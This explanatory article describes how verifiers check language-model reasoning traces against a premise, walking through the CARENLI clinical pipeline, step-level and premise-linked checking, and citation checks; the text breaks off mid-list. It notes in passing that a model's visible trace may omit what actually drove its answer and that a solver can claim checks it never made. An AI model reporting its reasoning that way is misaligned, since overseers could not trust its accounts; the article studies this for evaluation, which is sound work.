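# Checking a language model's reasoning against a premise with a verifier

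## What a verifier checks in a reasoning trace

A large language model that answers a question about a document usually writes out its reasoning before it gives the answer. Researchers check this reasoning with a *verifier*, which is either a second model or an ordinary computer program. The document, such as a trial report, a statute or a web page, is the *premise*, and the claim to judge against it is the *statement*. The model that judges the statement is the *solver*, and the steps it writes before its answer are its *reasoning trace*. The verifier checks whether these steps use only facts that the premise supports, and whether the solver followed the procedure that this type of problem requires.

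In the simplest setting, the solver answers with one of three labels from a research task called natural language inference. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test set of sentences with negations, defines the labels by whether the statement is true when the premise is true. The label is entailment if the statement must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The premise "She didn't promise to help him" contradicts "She promised to help him". It is neutral towards "She promised not to help him", because she may have made no promise at all.

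People do not always agree on these labels. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,000 sentence pairs. They showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 57,000 of the pairs got labels from five people, and all five agreed on 58% of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. When a solver and a verifier disagree about a neutral item, careful readers will sometimes disagree about it too.

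### True, grounded, valid and faithful

In this invented example, the premise is a trial report: *Forty adults with knee pain took ibuprofen for two weeks. Ten of them were over 65. Six of the forty had stomach pain.* The statement is *Most participants had no stomach pain*. The right label is entailment, and a sound trace is "Six of the forty had stomach pain, so 34 had none, and 34 is more than half."

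A step in such a trace is *true* if it matches the world. It is *grounded* if the premise supports it, or if it is background knowledge that the task allows. It is *valid* if it follows from the steps before it, and *faithful* if it records what actually led the model to its answer. These properties come apart:

| Step | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." | Truth | Grounding: the report contains nothing about how the drug acts |
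| "Six participants had stomach pain", where the trial had sixteen cases and the report has a misprint | Grounding | Truth |
| "Six of the forty had stomach pain, so ibuprofen relieves pain." | A true conclusion | Validity: the conclusion does not follow from the count |
| "Thirty-four of the forty had none, so most had none", from a model that had already guessed the label from the wording of the question | Truth, grounding and validity | Faithfulness |

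The ibuprofen step in the first row is correct, so a reader who knows some medicine will not question it. But somebody who asks what this report supports then gets an answer about ibuprofen in general, which could be wrong for the tablets in the trial if they had a protective coating.

Researchers differ on how much outside knowledge to allow. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) allows common knowledge within limits. For example, to work out how many apples a man eats in November at four a day, a solver may use the fact that November has 30 days, although it is not in the problem, but a step that gives November 29 days fails.

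*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning traces that people labelled step by step, is stricter. It requires every claim to have direct support in the supplied texts or follow from them by valid deduction, and it counts outside knowledge as an error. In one of its examples, a model wrote that its sources did not give the place where the film director Mario Bava died, but then chose Rome, partly because the only Polish embassy in the sources was there. No one rule suits every task, so whoever sets up the verifier has to decide what support a step needs and write that down. Otherwise, the step about November will pass one check and fail the next.

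Unlike the other properties, faithfulness cannot be established by a verifier that sees only the text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, call a visible trace "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism", since a model can leave out what drove its answer. The term is also ambiguous. Pham and colleagues use "context faithfulness" for roughly what others call grounding and "process faithfulness" for an accurate record of the model's own reasoning, and a trace can have either without the other.

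Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the field, found its criteria inconsistent and proposed four: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Their factuality includes groundedness, which is agreement with the text of the query, and also covers facts the model brings from its training, which they call parametric knowledge. The ibuprofen step therefore passes on factuality in this broad sense but fails on groundedness. Validity means freedom from logical error. Under some definitions they survey, a step must follow from earlier ones, while under others it only has to avoid contradicting them. Coherence means that a step's preconditions appear earlier in the trace. For example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42.

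Utility measures whether a step helps to reach the right final answer. It is the easiest of the four to score in bulk because it requires only a list of right answers. It can conflict with grounding, since an invented number that leads to the right label has high utility.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Suppose the solver had written, "The report lists 38 participants without side effects, so most had no stomach pain." A program that compares labels with an answer key would pass this trace because the label is right, even though the solver invented the number 38.

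Ling and colleagues give an example from GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. The question was how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The first probability is 3/6, or 50%, and the second is 25%, so the difference is 25 percentage points. The model counted only two numbers above 3, which gave 1/3, and only three even pairs out of 36, which gave 1/12. Both figures are wrong, but their difference is 1/4, which is the right answer.

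How often right answers and flawed reasoning occur together depends on the model and on who or what labels the reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50 to 69% of right answers had flawed reasoning across three small models of seven or eight billion parameters. It used an automatic score with a fixed cut-off to decide which reasoning was flawed, so these percentages are less trustworthy than the finding that the problem was worst on HotpotQA, a set of knowledge-heavy questions. Pham and colleagues used human labellers and found that 49.5% of test traces with at least one bad step still reached the right answer. That figure doesn't estimate the ordinary rate, because they chose traces that automatic judges disagreed about.

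The problem is milder in strong models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a false step. Most of these errors were slips that didn't undermine the conclusion, and the supporting argument failed in substance in only two solutions. Physics questions don't come with a long document that a model could misread, so the study is more relevant to validity than to grounding.

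The same study shows that giving the verifier the right answer does not help much, because the models were largely comparing final answers. Eight models read the solutions with and without the correct answer. Having it raised the share of flawed solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. When the final answer was right but a step was false, Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence of improvement (a change of −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3). They then told seven of the models that a solution's own wrong answer was correct. The share flagged was 66 points lower than when the models had the true answer, although the reasoning was unchanged.

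Checking steps is harder than checking answers, for people as well. In that study, physicists and a pair of debating AI models judged the solutions separately. They agreed on whether the final answer was right in 96% of cases, and on whether the solution contained an error in 79%. When both identified a first false step, they chose the same one about half the time.

### Early work on checking steps

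The case for checking the reasoning as well as the answer predates these models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one language model on the final answers to school arithmetic problems and another on worked solutions. The models' final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but the first made at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 11.4% for the second. Annotators disagreed enough to make both figures rough, but the group's best system reduced the rate to 3.4%. Uesato and colleagues cared about this rate because an answer key can be used to filter out bad traces that end in wrong answers, but not those that end in right ones.

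Six months later, OpenAI researchers did similar work at a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems, and trained a model to predict whether each step was correct. Training on step labels is called *process supervision*, and training on final answers is called *outcome supervision*. Their model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct give a score of about 0.60. When the model picked the best of many solutions to each test problem, its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, well above the rate for a model trained on outcomes. Because the test checked only final answers, the result shows that step labels help to find right answers, but is only indirect evidence about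 the quality of the reasoning behind them.

Ling and colleagues came closest to checking against a premise. They had the solver number the facts in the question and cite, at each step, the numbers it used. A step that relied on anything outside its cited facts had a grounding error. They wrote the validity of a trace *S* with steps *s*₁ to *s*ₘ as

*V*(*S*) = *V*(*s*₁) ∧ *V*(*s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *V*(*s*ₘ),

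where *V* is 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, and ∧ means "and". A single bad step makes the whole trace invalid, whatever its answer.

One test used six sets of 100 reasoning traces, half of them flawed. When GPT-3.5-turbo read each trace whole, it accepted 97% of the sound traces but caught only 7% of the flawed ones. When it read one step at a time, with only the facts that step cited, it caught 54% of the flawed traces but accepted only 85% of the sound ones. These percentages don't show how well current models would do. The method is still used, with stricter rules. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) lets a verifier pass a step of a proof only if everything the step uses is stated exactly and has either a proof or a precise source. The verifier leaves doubtful steps unresolved and may call a step flawed only if it can point to the flaw.

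### Checks the solver left out

A verifier can approve every fact in a trace and still fail to notice that the solver skipped a necessary check. For example, the statement paired with the ibuprofen report could instead be *Most participants over 65 had no stomach pain*. The solver writes that six of the forty participants had stomach pain and 34 had none, which is a clear majority, so the label is entailment. Every figure comes from the report or from correct arithmetic on it, but the solver never checked that its count covered the same people as the statement. Only ten participants were over 65, and all six cases could be among them, which would leave four of the ten without pain, so the right label is neutral.

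A *schema* is a written decision procedure for one type of problem, and it makes such checks explicit. For claims about part of a group it might run as follows:

1. Identify the subgroup in the statement.
2. Look for a count for that subgroup.
3. If the premise has none, work out the range that the totals allow.
4. Choose the label that holds across the whole range.

In the example, the number of people without pain could be anywhere from four to ten, and "most" is true at one end of that range and false at the other. *Procedural compliance* means that the trace includes the checks in the schema. The solver's trace omits the second and third checks.

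A strict check of validity could also catch this mistake, since a majority of forty people does not imply a majority of ten of them. But a verifier can judge validity from the trace and the premise alone, while to judge compliance it also needs the schema, because it has to know which steps are required to notice that one is missing. Skipping the step does not always produce a wrong label. If the report had only two cases of stomach pain, at least eight of the ten older participants would have had none, and the same trace would end in the right label. It would still fail the compliance check, and the same reasoning would give the wrong label for a report with six cases.

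In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined the two checks in one verifier for clinical reasoning, which returns separate verdicts on the facts and the pattern of reasoning. Separate verdicts show whether to remove an unsupported fact from the trace or add a missing check.

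## One complete audit, from premise to verdict

Jullien and colleagues' clinical verifier is one part of a larger system, CARENLI. They published the prompt for every part, so a reader can follow an item through the audit. The item used here comes from an earlier benchmark that three of the same researchers presented in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025). In the premise, 8 of 20 wounds (40%) treated with silver sulfadiazine, an antibacterial cream, had closed fully by day 14. The statement is that the cream accelerates wound healing within two weeks. The premise includes no untreated wounds for comparison, so the right label is neutral.

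CARENLI, as revised in January 2026, works through such an item in four stages:

(*p*, *s*) → *F* → (*y*, *τ*) → (*v*, *c*_f, *c*_p) → (*ȳ*, *τ̄*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *s* | The premise and the statement | The input |
| *F* | The family of reasoning that the problem belongs to | Router |
| *y*, *τ* | The label and the reasoning trace | Solver |
| *v* | The verdict on the trace | Verifier |
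| *c*_f, *c*_p | The critique of its facts and the critique of its procedure | Verifier |
| *ȳ*, *τ̄* | The corrected label and trace | Refiner |

Each stage is a language model with its own prompt. Jullien and colleagues tested the whole system on the 200 items in the version published in July 2026. It raised mean accuracy across four models from about 23%, when the models answered directly, to about 57%.

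The benchmark gave them reason to expect that a model could spot a fault it also commits. Six models labelled between a fifth and a quarter of its 40 items correctly. The researchers also asked the models true-or-false questions about the same items, such as whether the wound result fails to prove that the cream works "because there is no comparison group". The models got 92% of these right. The second task is much easier, because a guess is right half the time and the question mentions the missing group. But a verifier's prompt can also mention it, as CARENLI's does.

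### Sorting the problem by type

The router reads the premise and the statement and chooses one of four families: causal, compositional, epistemic or risk. It may not judge whether the statement is true. Many clinical questions fit more than one family, so the prompt has tie-breakers, which the router applies in order:

1. If the premise contains conflicting reports, the problem is epistemic.
2. If the statement ranks risks, or depends on a hazard that nobody has ruled out, it is a risk problem.
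3. If a causal claim depends on a combination of details such as dose, schedule, diagnosis and kidney function, it is compositional.
4. If the statement claims only that a treatment affects an outcome, it is causal.

The wound item reaches the fourth rule. The router returns its choice with a few short cues, and one of the sample cues in its prompt, "single-arm/no comparator", describes what matters about this item. The solver does not receive the cue because its prompt has slots for only the premise and the statement.

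People find this sorting easy. An expert in natural language inference, a doctor and a physician associate independently classified 50 items. Their agreement was 0.97 on the family and 0.92 on the label, on the scale that Bowman and colleagues used. The items came from templates, each designed around one kind of difficulty, so agreement on ordinary medical questions would probably be lower. The choice of family matters because a wrong one gives the solver and the verifier the same wrong schema.

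### What the four schemas demand

For a causal claim, the solver has to identify the treatment *T* and the outcome *Y*, then find a comparator such as a control group. Behind this is a definition of causal effect from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

CE(*T*, *Y*) = E[*Y* | do(*T* = 1)] − E[*Y* | do(*T* = 0)]

E stands for the average, do(*T* = 1) for a world in which everyone gets the treatment, and do(*T* = 0) for one in which nobody does. In the wound item, *Y* is whether a wound has closed by day 14. The report estimates the first term at 0.40 but gives no estimate for the second. The cream helped by 20 percentage points if 20% of the wounds would have closed without it, but did harm if 60% would have.

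The solver's prompt turns this into a labelling rule: entailment if the comparison favours the statement, contradiction if it points the other way, and neutral if it is missing or ambiguous. The paper's description of the schema conflicts with this rule, since it assigns contradiction to unsupported causal claims. The benchmark is also inconsistent, because its template labels causal items "contradiction" but its discussion of the wound item treats neutral as correct. Neutral is right under the usual definitions, since a report without a control group doesn't show that the cream fails. If the answer key followed the template, a solver that correctly followed its prompt would be marked wrong.

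The compositional schema applies when several clinical details have to fit together. In one benchmark item, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and chronic kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, and the statement to check is that this will improve her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys long term. Her eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 25. Below 30, metformin carries a serious risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. A solver that only checks the drug against the diagnosis and the dose against the drug will miss this, because metformin is a standard diabetes drug and the dose is ordinary. The schema therefore requires the solver to list all the factors and test the combination.

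This schema labels any violation a contradiction, which is looser than the strict logical definition. Metformin could lower this patient's blood sugar and still endanger her, so the label in effect means that the treatment is unsafe. A verifier that applied the strict definition could reject a trace that followed the schema perfectly.

Epistemic problems contain reports that cannot all be true. The solver treats each one as a claim by some source and ranks the sources:

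1. Recorded data, such as laboratory results and scans
2. Formal diagnostic criteria that the findings meet
3. A clinician's direct observations
4. A clinician's opinions
5. What the patient reports

It then discards the lowest-ranked claims until the rest are consistent, and answers neutral if a tie remains. For example, a woman has fever, flank pain, painful urination and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, but her physician attributes the pain to a pulled muscle. The culture outranks the physician's opinion, so the premise entails that she has a urinary tract infection. One model in the benchmark study described the infection as "reasonable based on objective evidence" but still answered contradiction because the physician disagreed.

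For risk, the solver weighs how likely each harm is against how severe it would be. The paper writes the risk of a statement *ψ* given a premise *φ* as

E_{*w* ~ Pr(*w* | *φ*)} [ Σ_{*e*} Pr(*e* | *w*) · *A*(*e*, *w*) ]

Here *w* is a possible state of affairs consistent with the premise, *e* is a harmful event relevant to the statement, and *A* is how much harm the event does. The sum gives the expected harm in one state of affairs, and the outer E averages it over all of them.

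In a trial of 70 patients, 20 had pain at the injection site and 3 had a heart attack. The statement to check is that injection-site pain posed the highest risk. Pain was about 6.7 times as common (20/3), so the heart attacks carry more expected harm as long as one heart attack is more than about 6.7 times as bad as a sore arm. The label is therefore contradiction. The solver doesn't do this calculation, because it is prompted to give only a ranking and not to invent numbers.

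Two schemas can give different verdicts on the same trace. In one of the paper's examples, a man has chest discomfort after meals, a normal endoscopy and no cardiac symptoms, and his physician diagnoses a heart attack. Under the epistemic schema, the solver's answer was contradiction, because nobody had done an ECG or a troponin test (the standard tests for a heart attack). The paper presents this as a success, but neutral seems the better label, because missing tests cannot show that the man did *not* have a heart attack. The risk schema lists this move as a fault, since the solver may not rule out a severe hazard without evidence.

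### The verifier's prompt

The verifier receives the premise, the statement and the solver's output, including the label, but no answer key. Its prompt asks for two checks.

The fact check covers medical knowledge stated or assumed in the solver's reasoning, such as treatment regimens, standards of care and disease subtypes. A fact passes if the premise supports it or it is a generally accepted clinical regularity. This rule is looser than Pham and colleagues', so CARENLI's verifier could accept the claim that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach.

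The pattern check compares the reasoning with the schema for the family. Each family has its own version of the prompt, with its own list of faults:

| Family | Faults the verifier has to flag |
|---|---|
| Causal | Treating a number as proof of an effect without a comparator or an order in time; leaving out the treatment or the outcome; using an unrelated outcome |
| Compositional | Ignoring a clear dependency between factors; choosing entailment when a required factor is missing; choosing contradiction without identifying the violation |
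| Epistemic | Accepting a clinician's opinion over stronger objective evidence; overlooking a conflict in the premise; choosing a label without weighing the sources |
| Risk | Ranking by frequency alone; ruling out a severe hazard without evidence; inventing probabilities or tests; failing to justify a management decision in light of severe risks that remain open |

The verifier returns four fields. `fact_verification` and `pattern_verification` each contain "correct" or "incorrect", so the *v* in the notation is two verdicts in practice. `fact_reasoning` lists the unsupported facts with corrections, and `pattern_reasoning` lists the mistakes in procedure with the smallest changes that would fix them. No field contains a new label, so the verifier can reject a trace without giving an answer of its own.

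The prompt contains two instructions to judge only the solver's output, "not the statement or premise". The verifier still has to read both, but it should not count their flaws against the solver. The statement about the cream is unsupported, so a solver that points this out and answers neutral is correct. A verifier that looked for unsupported claims anywhere in the input would reject this correct trace. It would also reject a good trace about the urinary infection, where the physician's mistake is in the premise on purpose and the trace has to discuss it.

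Two details of the prompts weaken the audit. The verifier is allowed to accept a required check that is only "implicitly" present, so a trace can pass without mentioning a comparator if the verifier judges that one was implied. This avoids rejecting good reasoning for being brief, but it leaves later readers of the trace with no record of the check. The epistemic prompt also contradicts itself, asking for the four fields and then ending with an instruction to return a single label, "correct" or "incorrect". A verifier that followed the last line would give the refiner no critique, so anyone who reuses the prompt should delete that line.

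### The refiner's rules

The refiner receives everything the verifier had, plus the verifier's four fields. Its task is to carry out the critique and change as little else as possible. The rules depend on the two verdicts:

| Check | If the verdict is "incorrect" | If the verdict is "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Remove every fact the verifier listed. Insert the verifier's correction only if the premise or accepted medical knowledge supports it; otherwise leave the fact out and explain what is missing. | Add no new facts beyond the premise and accepted medical knowledge. |
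| Pattern | Make the smallest changes that bring the reasoning into line with the schema. | Keep the structure of the reasoning. Clearer wording is allowed. |

The condition on corrections matters because the verifier is also a language model and can get a fact wrong. The refiner is supposed to check each correction before copying it into the trace. After the edits, it repeats the family's decision procedure and chooses the label, so a small edit to the reasoning can change the answer.

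The compositional refiner has an extra rule against introducing "unstated guideline rules, thresholds, or patient attributes". This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's examples, in which an elderly patient with leukaemia receives 120 mg/m² of fludarabine every day for 14 days. The solver rejected a statement that the treatment would help, because the standard course is 25 mg/m² a day for five days. The patient's total dose is more than 13 times as high (1,680 against 125 mg/m²). The standard dose isn't in the premise, so a strict refiner would have to remove it, and then nothing in the trace would show that the treatment is dangerous. A lenient refiner would keep it as accepted medical knowledge, which the prompt allows. The prompt doesn't specify whether a standard dose counts as accepted knowledge or as an unstated threshold.

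### The wound-healing item from start to finish

The router sends the item to the causal solver. The solver assumes that most of the wounds healed, takes this as evidence that the cream works, and answers entailment. The verifier finds one fault of each kind. In paraphrase, its four fields are:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `fact_verification` | Incorrect |
| `fact_reasoning` | The solver assumed that a majority healed, but the premise reports 40%. |
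| `pattern_verification` | Incorrect |
| `pattern_reasoning` | The solver inferred an effect without a comparator. With no control group, the label should be neutral. |

The refiner replaces the majority with the reported 40%, adds the missing check and finds no control group in the premise. In the corrected trace, 40% of the treated wounds had closed by day 14, but the report does not show how many would have closed without the cream, so the label is neutral.

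The missing comparator alone would have been enough to change the label. If the refiner fixed only the procedure and left in the false claim that a majority healed, the answer would still be neutral, because even a 90% healing rate doesn't show how untreated wounds heal. Fixing only the number would not guarantee a neutral answer. In the benchmark study, one model quoted the figure correctly but still wrote that 40% healed "supports the claim of accelerated healing". A verifier that checked only facts would have found nothing to correct in that trace.

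Correcting the number could also produce the right label for a bad reason. On the benchmark, models sometimes answered neutral because their reasoning treated 40% as too low to matter clinically. The pattern check should reject such a trace too, since the same reasoning would give entailment for a report of 80%.

The causal schema also has a gap, because its prompts accept a baseline measurement in place of a control group. Every wound is open at the start, so a solver could write that none had closed on day 0 and 40% had closed by day 14, and claim to have made the required comparison. But wounds also heal without treatment, so this comparison doesn't supply the second term in Pearl's definition. The paper's description of the schema includes controlling for other causes that could explain the result (confounding), but the causal prompts leave this out. A verifier that followed its prompt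 exactly could approve this trace and an answer of entailment.

### Procedural checks outside medicine

CARENLI's pattern check depends on a language model's reading of a paragraph of prose. Fixed rules can do some of this work if the solver writes its trace in a set format. Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, had models answer questions about pictures of physical scenes by filling in four parts: the initial state, the change, the resulting state and the answer. A program then checks the trace in three stages:

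1. The *schema* check looks for the required fields and the right types of data. Here the word means a file format, not a decision procedure. If this check fails, the program skips the others.
2. The *state* check tests the initial scene. Every force has to act on a listed object, gravity has to point down, one object cannot be both above and below another, and no temperature can be under −273.15 °C.
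3. The *transition* check tests the change. The acceleration has to agree with the direction of the force, the resulting state has to match the predicted change, and the initial state cannot contain a phrase such as "post-collision".

The program also compares the final answer with the trace, and it can abstain when a problem leaves out necessary information, such as the amount of friction. CARENLI's verifier must return either "correct" or "incorrect". Across seven models, 18% to 42% of right answers came with a trace that failed the checks.

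These rules are easy to inspect, but they contain little physics. The program finds directions by looking for keywords. It lists "right" and "accelerates" as positive and "left" and "decelerates" as negative, so a correct statement that a cart accelerates to the left contains a word from both lists. Bourigault describes the rules as shallow and also tried adding a language model as a judge. On four models' answers to 194 questions, the rules alone assigned 120 fault labels, and the rules and judge together assigned 813. The combination reports a fault if either the rules or the judge finds one, so some of the extra labels will be false alarms.

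A written trace has a further weakness, which is that a solver can claim to have made a check without making it. This is harder when the check is an action that leaves a record. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, study agents, which are language models that use tools such as search functions, and they test the log of tool calls against rules in temporal logic. One rule is

G(search → F cite)

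G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point", so the agent has to follow every search with a citation. Other rules require a particular call, forbid one, or require every name and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. In the paper's example of why this matters, a triage agent skips a required check for contraindications, and its work counts as incorrect even if its recommendation is right.

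Each rule *κ*ᵢ has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the agent obeyed:

*C* = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢ over violated rules) / (Σ *w*ᵢ over all rules)

With ten equally weighted rules, an agent that skips only the contraindication check scores 0.9. That score could be useful partial credit in training, but it would be misleading as a grade for a triage system. Ling and colleagues' rule, under which one bad step makes the whole trace invalid, suits that case better. Elkoussy and Perez can also enforce some rules during the run by blocking a call that would break them. They cannot do this for a rule like the one about citations, because the agent might still comply at any point before it finishes. A log entry for a contraindication check proves only that the agent ran the check, not that it took the result into account.

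All these checks need somebody to write the procedure in advance, which is difficult for open-ended work such as a mathematical proof. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the solver write a plan, usually of six to ten steps, each with its own goal. The verifier then applies two tests to each step. The "Goal Gate" tests whether the step delivered what the plan promised, and the "Logic Gate" tests whether its argument is correct. For example, a step meant to prove a claim in both directions fails the Goal Gate if it proves only one, even if it passes the Logic Gate. The verifier can accept the step, challenge it, send the solver back to an earlier step or propose a new plan. When it challenges a step, the solver may defend its argument before the system decides what to do. CARENLI's solver cannot respond to a critique, so a mistaken one goes straight to the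 refiner.

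## Tying each claim in the trace to its source

CARENLI's verifier returns one verdict on all the facts in a trace, so it marks the trace "incorrect" whether one number is invented or many are. Its critique is supposed to list the bad facts, but it doesn't have to give a source for the good ones. Other systems split the trace into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own, link each claim to whatever supports it, and check each one separately against that support.

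### Splitting, linking and labelling

The sound trace about the ibuprofen report was "Six of the forty had stomach pain, so 34 had none, and 34 is more than half." It contains three claims:

| Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Six of the forty participants had stomach pain. | The third sentence of the report |
| 2. Thirty-four had none. | Claim 1 |
| 3. Thirty-four is more than half of the participants. | Claims 1 and 2 |

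Claim 3 needs claim 1 as well as claim 2, because "more than half" depends on the total of forty. Links like this are easy to leave out, but a verifier given only claim 2 could not check whether 34 was a majority.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, have the solver write its trace in this form from the start. Each step consists of a claim, the identifiers of the passages it cites and, optionally, the solver's confidence in it. A separate verifier then gives each claim one of four labels, illustrated here with the ibuprofen report:

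| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Entailed | Six of the forty participants had stomach pain. |
| Contradicted | Half of the participants had stomach pain. |
| Not in context | Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. |
| Unverifiable | The number of cases was disappointing. |

The system derives its answer only from the verified claims. A verifier with only two labels would reject all of the last three examples, although they should be handled differently. The contradicted claim needs correcting, the one absent from the premise needs a source, and the last is an opinion that no source could settle.

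Splitting the premise into short facts can also help. In *PAVE*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini rewrite retrieved passages as short standalone facts, draft an answer from them, score how well the facts supported the draft and revise it if the score was low. On 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase in the passage, scoring drafts against the raw passages raised accuracy only from 62.4% to 63.6%, while splitting the passages first raised it to 95.1%. Splitting helped much less on medical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, where accuracy was 71.2% without scoring, 71.9% with scoring against the raw passages and 73.3% with splitting first.

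Better checking may explain only part of the SQuAD result. In a sample of 100 questions, the median answer shrank from 71 tokens (roughly, words) to 2, the same as the median reference answer, so the facts may have helped the model give the short answers that the test rewards. The method also risks carrying errors forward, because the scorer receives the rewritten facts and not the passages. If the rewriting turned "six of the forty" into "six of those over 65", every later check would use the wrong fact. Linking each fact to its original wording would let a verifier catch this.

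### Checking a step against its own premises

Ling and colleagues required the solver to number its facts and cite them as it went. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have a model add the links afterwards, so their method works on a trace in any style. They call the result a PARC, and they use "premises" for the earlier steps that a step depends on, with the question counted as step 0. A set *P*ᵢ contains the premises of step *s*ᵢ if it meets two conditions:

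- *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ) = 1
- *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ without *s*ⱼ) = 0, for every *s*ⱼ in *P*ᵢ

*F* is 1 if a reader could verify the step from the given set and 0 otherwise. The set must therefore be sufficient and contain nothing unnecessary.

One reason to show the verifier only this set is that irrelevant text distracts language models. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that models reading the whole trace are biased towards marking steps as correct.

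Links also help the verifier distinguish a mistake from its consequences. Suppose the solver misreads the ibuprofen report and writes that 16 participants had stomach pain, so 24 had none, which is more than half. The subtraction is right, but it starts from a wrong number. Mukherjee and colleagues use the term *accumulation error* for a step that is valid in itself but depends on a faulty one. If the verifier only marked this step wrong, the refiner could try to repair a correct subtraction.

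In one procedure, a model finds each step's premises, checks the step's arithmetic in isolation, and checks its logic against those premises. A program then follows the links between steps and marks every sound step that depends on a faulty one.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset called PERL from four collections of mathematics problems. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions, and they sampled 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones. GPT-4o then inserted errors into the right solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked a tenth of the data by hand, and in 71 samples they disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. The labels therefore have an error rate of perhaps 7%, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

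The larger models found the premises easily. GPT-4o found 90 to 94% of them, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 70B found 96 to 98%. A missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify, while an extra one only adds clutter, so these figures matter more than the number of unnecessary premises the models added.

The next table gives the models' accuracy at classifying steps as correct, wrong or an accumulation error, for school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH):

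| Model | GSM8K, all earlier steps | GSM8K, own premises | MATH, all earlier steps | MATH, own premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 79.8% | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1% | 80.6% | 67.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 60.2% | 54.9% |

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the improvement as 6 to 16 percentage points, but the smallest Llama got worse on the harder problems. The method also produced more false alarms. On MATH solutions with right answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 91.9% to 65.4% even on the school problems.

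Part of the improvement comes from the program that follows the links. On wrong solutions to the school problems, GPT-4o identified 13% of accumulation errors when it had to name them itself, and 45% when the program derived them. Accuracy on ordinary errors, which the model had to find by reading in both conditions, rose only from 48% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 61% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B. These smaller gains better indicate how much a narrow context helps a model to judge.

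All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still use the method. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) has GPT-5 list the premises of each step and explain why each is necessary. For newer models, writing and sourcing the claims is harder than linking them. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) uses 2,417 questions that each require two to four facts from different paragraphs. Given the intermediate questions and answers and asked only for the links, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.994 and GPT-5 scored 0.986, where 1 means every link is right and none is unnecessary. When the models also had to answer the intermediate questions and cite paragraphs, their citations scored 0.88 and 0.85 on a similar scale.

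The models then had to do the splitting as well, given only the question and the paragraphs. Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the links and GPT-5 recovered 81%. Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 92% on questions with two steps to 81% on questions with four. Both models came out in 2025, so current ones may do better, but anyone using a verifier should expect missing claims in long traces.

A step that doesn't follow from the premises it cites may be a bad inference, or it may only lack a link to a premise it needs. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) separates these cases by translating each step into formal logic and testing it first against the premises its writer cited, then against all the original premises. If claim 3 in the ibuprofen trace cited only claim 2, it would fail the first test and pass the second, so adding a link would fix it. "Ibuprofen relieves pain" would fail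 both tests, even with more links added.

### Source identifiers and quotation checks

A system can refuse to accept a claim that has no source. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes one called EvidenceLoop, which answers questions by searching Wikipedia. It stores every text it retrieves under an identifier such as EID-042. To propose an answer, the solver has to break it into atomic claims and attach an identifier to each. The verifier then fetches the full texts and checks three things:

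1. Each text supports the claim that cites it.
2. The claims together support the answer.
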